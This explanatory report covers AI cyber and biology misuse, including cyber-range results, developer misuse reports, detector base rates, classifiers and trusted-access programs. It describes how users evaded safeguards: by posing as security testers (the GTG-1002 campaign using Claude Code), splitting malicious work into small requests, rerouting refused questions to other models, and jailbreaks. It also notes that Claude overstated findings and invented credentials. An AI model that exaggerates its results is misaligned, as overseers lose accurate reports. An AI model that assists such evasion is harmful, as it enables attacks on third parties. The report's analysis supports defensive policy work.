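| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
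| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for the two Astra models and notes that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used the range.

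### How a range differs from a defended network

The Last Ones was an easy target in important respects. It had no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

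Zero Energy addresses part of that objection. It has automated protection on its computers, separate administrative zones and encrypted or signed internal traffic. But it has no security team, human or automated, to notice an intruder and respond, and AISI had to switch off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network is also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations now depend on. A badly configured router unintentionally gave the models access to internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

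Other features of the test understate the danger. Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could all improve the results, which AISI described as "a floor, not a ceiling". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organizations on security, observes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, a point that matters more to the hospital.

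Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Haigh knows those networks well, but AISI's ranges can't confirm his judgment because nobody has measured how closely they resemble an average company's network.

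### Real software

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the set of thresholds it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

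Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in a widely used browser component. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so it also tested Astra on 20 that became known more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

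One browser and one operating system fall short of "many" critical systems, so OpenAI's classification involved judgment, as Anthropic's did, though OpenAI judged that its model had crossed the threshold. Zero Energy has since provided something close to an outside test of the second condition, because it required a start-to-finish attack given only a goal. The test was partial because it lacked a security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, supports the first condition. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified.

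*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines whether Mythos Preview adds much to what attackers already had. It separates finding a flaw from *exploiting* it, which means turning it into something an attacker can use. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

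Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities that came to light in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, soon after Anthropic had given a group of companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploiting them.

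### Hacking and biology compared

The evidence of a real hazard is stronger for hacking than for biology. A government institute, an outside evaluator and the developer all found that the newest models can do most or all of a difficult attack by themselves, against simulated networks and to some extent against real software. The gains between one model and the next are large enough to see in a handful of runs. Attackers have also begun to use such tools, as in the AI-assisted attacks on governments that The Jakarta Post mentions in passing. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, and the models made no clear difference in the one sizeable trial of that work.

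Biology has better measurements of uplift because its trials include a comparison group that uses only the internet. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker. This may hardly matter for a novice, because someone who could never have broken into Zero Energy starts with a success rate of about zero. Nearly everything the model achieves then counts as uplift, provided that the novice can get a model to do it with its safeguards on. A practiced criminal group might gain mainly speed and lower costs, which the ranges do not measure.

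The weaker evidence in biology doesn't justify treating the risk as small. A biological attack could kill far more people than most network intrusions, and the reassuring result comes from an underpowered trial of models that developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues took about eight months from the first laboratory session to publication, so results from even a prompt repeat with the models of late 2026 would appear in the second half of 2027.

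## Why is an authorized user a threat that logins do not stop?

The man with the toxic agent logs in to the chatbot like any other customer, and he passes the company's two software checks without deception. *Authentication* confirms who he is, using something only he should have, such as a password or a code sent to his phone. *Authorization* determines what he may do, based on which models his plan includes and how many messages he can send.

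Software can enforce only permissions that depend on something it can detect, such as a file, a model or a number of messages. A login system can limit the large model to certain customers, but it cannot withhold the model from those who plan to poison somebody, because it cannot detect such plans.

Stronger logins would stop some people who use someone else's access. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the strings of characters that programs send in place of a password. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the activist built a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys and rotated among them, so the traffic blended in with the owners' own. If the owners had protected their keys better, the activist would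 have been shut out, at least until signing up for an account.

### The insider comparison

Security staff have long dealt with people who pass both checks and do harm anyway. An *insider threat* is someone, usually an employee or contractor, who abuses legitimate access to an organization's assets. Suppose a hospital records clerk copies the patient database and sells it. The clerk's password is valid, and the job requires access to the records. Hospitals guard against this by screening the people they hire, limiting each of them to the records the job requires, and watching for behavior that doesn't fit the job, such as downloading 40,000 files at three in the morning.

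The chatbot company can copy some of the hospital's measures, especially monitoring. But the hospital can work out what normal use looks like from the clerk's job, while a customer of a general-purpose chatbot has no job description. Many students, for example, ask about chemistry at three in the morning. The hospital has also interviewed the clerk and can dismiss and sue them. The company has never met most of its customers, and one who loses an account can open another under a different name.

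The clerk takes something that belongs to the hospital, whereas the subscriber gets the answer he paid for. The hospital has its own reasons to catch the clerk, since it will have to deal with angry patients and perhaps regulators. The subscriber's victim is an outsider, and the company may never learn of the poisoning. Security programs mostly look for people who hurt their employer, though insiders sometimes harm outsiders, as in the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a US Army scientist.

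One kind of customer misuse does resemble the clerk's theft. In *distillation*, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models' abilities, but had seen no direct attacks on AI models or products by advanced state-backed hacking groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) reports that those groups were using AI for coding, studying targets and researching known vulnerabilities.

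### What developers have recorded

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish accounts of misuse they have caught. Most of the customers they describe wanted help with work that criminals and governments already did before chatbots existed. Google (2025) reported that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China had tried to use AI for tasks ranging from reconnaissance to data theft. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including malware developers and an organized scam operation apparently in Cambodia. Its next update described cases ranging from romance scams to fake legal services, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026).

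Some of these efforts achieved little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of accounts, likely in China, whose operators used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on that country. They posed as Americans and posted complaints that data centers were raising electricity bills, but hardly anyone responded. OpenAI has a stake in that debate, though it acknowledged that the campaign had not visibly shifted opinion.

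In September 2026, Anthropic published more serious cases from the preceding nine months. Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products could not detect it. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours.

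Anthropic also described five cases in biology. They involved working scientists, one of whom was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The two who most resemble the subscriber used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, but they worked in state research programs, with colleagues and laboratories.

The companies seldom caught anyone through the login. Their classifiers detected some cases, and investigators often relied on evidence from outside the conversations.

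| Customer | What they wanted | What helped expose or identify them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Components for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency | Posts about the work in a criminal group's Telegram channel | OpenAI |
| Chinese-speaking phishing operators | Deceptive emails and repairs to their tools | An email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages | OpenAI |
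| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Propaganda, staff contracts and forged documents | A tip from an outside investigative group | Anthropic |
| Platform reselling AI access to virologists | A grant application for making chikungunya virus more transmissible | A classifier that blocked the request, followed by an investigation | Anthropic |

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, and these had the highest average risk scores.

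Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks because they included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, Anthropic's own classifiers and Claude supplied parts of the score, and, as they acknowledge, better detection may account for some of the rise.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reached different but compatible conclusions about how much their models helped hackers. In October 2025 OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities. A year later Anthropic concluded that single operators were running campaigns that had recently required skilled teams. Anthropic measures this help by speed, scale and depth, and it agrees that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The models had also improved in the meantime. OpenAI's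 finding may not hold for much longer, since in May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic gives the groups it tracks numbers beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The best known is GTG-1002, the subject of Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It had targeted about thirty organizations and broken into a few.

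The operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a machine set up for security testing and connected it to ordinary open-source tools. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude scanned the targets' systems and exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the internal network. It collected passwords and keys, used them to get further into the network, and packaged the data it found. The operators chose the targets and directed the final download. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

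GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 on Guru and colleagues' risk scale. It used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalog of hacking methods, but dozens of medium-risk accounts and several low-risk ones used about as many, so counting suspicious techniques would not have singled it out. It differed from them because its operators had built software that let Claude link the techniques into one continuous attack.

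Security researchers criticized the report. Kevin Beaumont and others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file signatures that let other organizations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Critics also doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and noted that existing defenses can detect the open-source tools involved. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic itself had reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work.

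The complaint about missing evidence is fair. Outsiders had to take the 80 to 90% figure and the attribution to China on trust, and a company that sells AI may benefit from a reputation for powerful models. Anthropic has since published indicators for several of its 2026 cases. The criticism weakens the claim about authorized users less, because Anthropic was admitting that customers had got past its safeguards by lying about their jobs, which is embarrassing for the company and easy to believe.

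### What the reports leave out

These are all cases that somebody caught. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. The cases don't show how many customers misuse models, or what share of that misuse the companies find. Published cases also omit the innocent customers whom the same detectors flagged.

The companies can see what a customer asked for but often cannot see what the customer did with the output. OpenAI could not verify whether the phishing operators went on to automate their mailings, or which model they used if they did. Attackers also combine models from several companies, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes, so each company sees only part of an operation. The platform that served virologists, for example, was built to send a question to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse it.

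### Reading intent from a request

Suppose a hospital's IT contractor and a man planning to rob the hospital both paste the same server code into a chatbot and ask it to find security flaws. The two requests are identical, and so is the best answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats this as inherent in using language models for cybersecurity. The chatbot could ask the user's purpose, but the user can lie, as GTG-1002's operators did. Anthropic notes that in its biology cases, people who openly state a malicious purpose tend to be less sophisticated.

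A user can also divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless. OpenAI's models refused the Russian-speaking developer's direct requests for malware, so he asked for building blocks, each with legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. An Iranian group did much the same with Claude, which refused nine out of ten of their openly malicious requests but was less consistent once they split the work across smaller sessions. One piece might be a login page, which looks like ordinary web design work but can be used to steal passwords.

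In other cases, even a careful reading of a single conversation would not have revealed the misuse. A Chinese company ran a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while advertising the service as fully human. The instructions it gave Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the false advertising never appeared in the conversations.

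Biology is harder still, because even the person asking may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In one of Anthropic's own cases, a customer had Claude draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. But a scientist who knows which gene to delete to weaken a virus can use the same knowledge to make it more dangerous.

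Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical areas, and so can't allow beneficial work while preventing harm. Anthropic also wants to consider the account and the institution behind it. OpenAI looks for patterns of behavior over time, because many requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, could be innocent or abusive. Patterns contain more information than single messages, but any detector will still make mistakes, and on a service with many users even a small error rate affects many people.

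### A detector that is usually right

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious users | 950 | 50 |
| 99,999,000 other users | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

The detector flags about 100,950 accounts, and 950 of them, less than 1%, are malicious. This share is small because the *base rate*, the share of malicious people among all users, is low. One user in 100,000 is malicious, whereas the detector wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the malicious share of flagged accounts. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 105,000.

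If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would cut off about 105 innocent customers for each malicious one. The innocent customers would include a disproportionate number of toxicologists, virologists and security testers, whose work resembles misuse and who may have the most to gain from the model. The ban might also do little to stop the malicious users. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, its operator was back within days. The surveillance system in Mali runs on its owners' computers, so a ban on Claude has no effect on it.

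Human reviewers could check the flagged accounts before anyone lost access. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for a dozen people. A large company could do this once, but the detector would have to keep running and would flag more accounts. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each message instead of each account, and the errors were independent, a customer who sent 100 harmless messages would have nearly a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. Reviewers also have the same trouble judging intent as the software, and 15 minutes may not be enough to tell a vaccine project from a bioweapons project.

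A second detector, just as accurate but with unrelated errors, would narrow the flagged accounts to about 900 malicious users and 100 others. But two programs that read the same conversations tend to make the same mistakes, and both would probably flag the toxicologist. The second check therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as the phishing address, the Telegram posts and the outside tip in the companies' own cases. Identity checks and access tiers could supply more evidence of this kind.

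A company can also narrow the group it searches. If all 1,000 malicious users were among 1 million accounts that had asked about sensitive subjects, the same detector would flag about 1,950 accounts, and nearly half would be malicious. To do this, the company must keep a list of everyone who asks about those subjects.

Anthropic sometimes acts without judging a user's intent. It banned the accounts of the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. A false location is much easier to establish than a plan to cause harm, but the subscriber has not broken this rule if he lives in a country where Claude is offered.

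Each of these measures reduces customers' privacy. Reviewing every flagged account in the example would have strangers read the conversations of 99,999 innocent people, some of whom had asked about their health, marriages or legal troubles. Looking for patterns over weeks also requires the company to keep those conversations. Some business customers use services that promise zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing they send. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide its traffic, and Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biological abilities safely. However, a hospital that runs patient records through a chatbot has good reason to want none of that data stored.

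## How can a developer limit what its own customers get from a model?

A login controls who may use a service. To stop the man with the toxic agent, the chatbot company has to control what each customer can get from it, and for what kind of work. It can detect the subject of his questions but not his purpose. It can also ask people who want help with dangerous subjects to prove what they do for a living.

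Anthropic used both kinds of evidence on June 9, 2026, when it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with new safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a program that had given a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies access to Anthropic's strongest models since April. Both cost the same, but security teams using Mythos 5 could get help with cybersecurity work that the public could not get from Fable 5.

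### Refusals and classifiers

The simplest safeguard is to train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Users can get around this by rewording a request or lying about their purpose, because the model's decision to refuse depends on its own understanding of the request.

Developers therefore add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revises a classifier. Staff write rules about which content is in scope, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and consult experts on them. They turn the rules into training examples, retrain the classifier on those examples and test the result.

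When one of Fable 5's classifiers detects a request in a restricted area, the system passes it to a weaker model and tells the user, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and most biology and chemistry questions went to it, so the subscriber might still have received an answer. If Opus 4.8 could have supplied his missing step, the fallback would not have stopped him. But Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so he would have learned nothing that he couldn't have learned before Fable 5's release. The fallback limits the additional uplift from a new model without reducing the uplift already available from older ones.

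A mistaken fallback also harms an innocent customer less than a mistaken ban does. The customer gets one weaker answer but keeps the account, so a developer can tolerate a much less accurate detector.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block harmful requests, ambiguous ones and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, it blocked almost everything at first. Anthropic explains that the same work can be both useful and dangerous. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

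### Monitoring, stored data and bans

A developer can detect a harmful project split into harmless-looking pieces only by looking across many requests, so it has to store those requests. Anthropic announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' platforms. It said it would use the data to find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake.

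Thirty days may not be long enough. The subscriber had been stuck for weeks, and a patient person could spread the pieces over a few months or across several companies' models.

If monitoring turns up misuse, the developer can close the account, but by then the customer has the answers and may come back with a new account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one of the biology researchers Anthropic cut off had connected from an unsupported region through virtual machines in the United States, using an automatically generated account. An account like that can be replaced in a few minutes, so a ban deters more if opening a new one requires a passport.

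### Identity, occupation and trusted access

Anthropic and OpenAI require identification from people who want fewer restrictions, though not from everyone who uses their chatbots. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI checks individuals' government ID and runs the kind of know-your-customer checks that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to use a vetted person's account.

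An identity check would not have exposed the subscriber, who presumably has a valid passport, so the companies also ask applicants about their work. When an applicant describes their work and proves that they do it, the chatbot company has a job description to compare their behavior with, as the hospital does for its records clerk.

A developer can limit what its customers get through *trusted access*, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted version of a model. OpenAI's program for cybersecurity began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products.

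| Tier | Who can apply | What approval adds | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity, a description of the work, account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | The above, plus evidence of the team's security work and a statement that it has controls such as background checks |
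| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The above, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Identity, intended use, account security |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, access to specialized cyber models | The organization, its security work and its intended use |

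OpenAI handles GPT-6 Astra, the model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, much as Fable and Mythos are handled. Ordinary customers can use Astra with standard safeguards. Organizations with Red approval can use it with relaxed safeguards, but these are off by default and must be turned on for a request. Users with only Blue approval get the same Astra as the public. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires a separate approval.

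In both programs, the developer decides who gets access. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Specialized Access is the only tier for which it reviews every organization with the US government. Some restrictions remain after approval; in every tier, for example, Anthropic forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which knock a service offline.

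### Does vetting keep out the people it is meant to?

The argument for vetting customers is that a hospital's IT contractor and a robber might paste the same server code into a chatbot. Without vetting, the developer must treat them alike, either withholding its best tools from the contractor or giving them to the robber. If the contractor can prove their occupation and the robber can't, the developer can give those tools to the contractor alone.

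GTG-1002's operators only had to say that they worked for a security company. But to get Red Team Access as a small testing firm, they would need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A criminal in a hurry would probably go elsewhere, but a state intelligence service could set up such a firm or take over a real one.

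Anthropic's security requirements address account takeover. Applicants for Red Team Access must state that they replace their API keys at least every seven days and that their login methods resist phishing. These measures would have hindered the activist who ran a campaign on other people's exposed keys. They don't protect against a front company with genuine testers and good security. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the extra checks to prevent all misuse.

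### How often the safeguards stop harm

Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5 are strong but limited. With its classifiers on, the model made no progress on a set of hacking evaluations, though the evaluators didn't try to get around the classifiers. An unnamed outside partner also sent the model harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. It complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, each test was a single message, and a real attacker can keep trying over a long conversation.

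Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AISI made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

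A narrower jailbreak caused trouble three days after Fable 5's release. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to suspend the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

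This evidence suggests that the jailbreak bypassed part of the safety margin but did not give access to the dangerous capabilities behind it. Anthropic ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on sale, but anyone with the Amazon report could test the other models and easily refute the conclusion if it were false. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

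The episode showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1, the next version, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

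Because any single safeguard will sometimes fail, Anthropic relies on several, an approach it calls defense in depth. How much this helps depends on how often they fail on the same requests. If a trained refusal and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If the same rewordings get past both, the rate is still one in ten. Refusals and classifiers both work from the text of the conversation, so their mistakes probably overlap. Identity checks use different evidence, so their mistakes should overlap less with those of the other two.

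### How often they stop legitimate work

Anthropic reports that the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure counts harmful and harmless requests together, so it isn't an error rate. It also averages over all customers, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits. If 4% of sessions concerned restricted subjects and the classifiers triggered in exactly those sessions, the overall rate would be only 4%, but a virologist asking about those subjects would get the weaker model every time.

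Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensics tasks to Opus 4.8. Defenders do these tasks every day, though the tests were one person's. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

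Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. In August it reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and doctors with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

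Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that users of Claude Code would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A classifier can trigger less often because it has become more accurate or because its owner permits more, and the 60% figure doesn't separate the two.

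Anthropic's figures also don't show how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use. To count them, Anthropic would have to know which requests were harmful, and then it could block them. OpenAI gives no error rates in its guides to Daybreak, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' error rates.

### Privacy

Anthropic's 30-day rule took zero data retention away from business customers who had relied on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the 30-day window matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and that safety monitoring and possible government visibility have become "adjacent concepts". Forrester does not report that the government reads customers' conversations, and the order concerns models rather than customer data, but a hospital's lawyers may still want stronger assurance.

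Anthropic responded by promising not to train models on the stored conversations, to log every time a person reads them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which business customers, rather than Anthropic, store the data on infrastructure they control. Automated systems still look for misuse, but by default the customer does any human review.

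This suits a bank worried about one rogue employee, but it works poorly if the organization itself is the problem, because the reviewers would work for the people they review. That would have been the case at the platform that served virologists. Meanwhile, customers eligible for the new system could use Fable 5.1 with no retention, and in early December the system was still not generally available.

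### Small laboratories and excluded countries

Vetting favors people who already have credentials. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled they are, and a small testing firm must be at least a year old. In an AppSec Santa newsletter (2026), a researcher who lost access and regained it within three hours concluded that Anthropic seemed to look for public work linked to an organization, such as published write-ups, credited vulnerabilities and conference talks. That would favor established researchers over talented beginners.

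Access decisions can also look arbitrary from outside. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had approved them instantly, while OpenAI turned them down even though they had passed the identity check. OpenAI's support staff had no way to escalate the case.

Biologists have had fewer access programs to apply for. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it set up an access program with the US government. By September it had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research. It planned to open the program more widely.

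In some countries, an organization can't get access however much evidence it provides. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere, and Mythos 5.1 went first to a set of US organizations. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons Anthropic might turn down an organization, including the organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. The concern is reasonable, because a government can order an honest company to cooperate. But the company can't remove that risk by improving its own conduct, and its networks need defending as much as anyone else's.

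Anthropic replies to the biologists that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone, including users with no interest in biology. It estimates the delay at weeks or months. Excluded users also keep the ordinary models, which can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. The argument is convincing for a temporary block but gets weaker the longer the block lasts. If a small laboratory waits a year while a large one has access, the large one may make a discovery first.

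### Companies as licensors

Governments usually decide who may handle dangerous materials, but the two companies that sell these models decide who gets their full abilities, and they may have their own interests in the decision. Reuters reported in *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, published by Business Standard, that Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and planned to start drug programs. A spokesperson said that the laboratory wasn't specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a biotech company that applies for access to Mythos 5.1 may be describing its research to a future competitor.

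The companies can reply that somebody has to decide, and that they know the most about what their models can do and see misuse first. The US government already takes part in the highest cyber tier and the biology program. Its involvement reduces the commercial conflict of interest but may not reassure a laboratory in a country on poor terms with the United States. A refused applicant, whether legitimate or malicious, can try another developer. Anthropic wants the rules for frontier developers written into regulation that applies equally to all of them, which would take some of the choice away from the company.

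Refused applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. A public licensing agency would normally have to give reasons and allow an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. The companies could do both without admitting anyone they now refuse for good cause, though they would have to keep some reasons vague to avoid teaching impostors how to pass.

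## What changes if model weights are guarded as hazardous material?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and identity checks, and can train away its refusals. The weights are intellectual property, so a theft would cost the company money. If the model has dangerous capabilities, the weights are also hazardous material, and a theft could do far greater harm to people who have never used the model.

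### What a security measure is worth, and to whom

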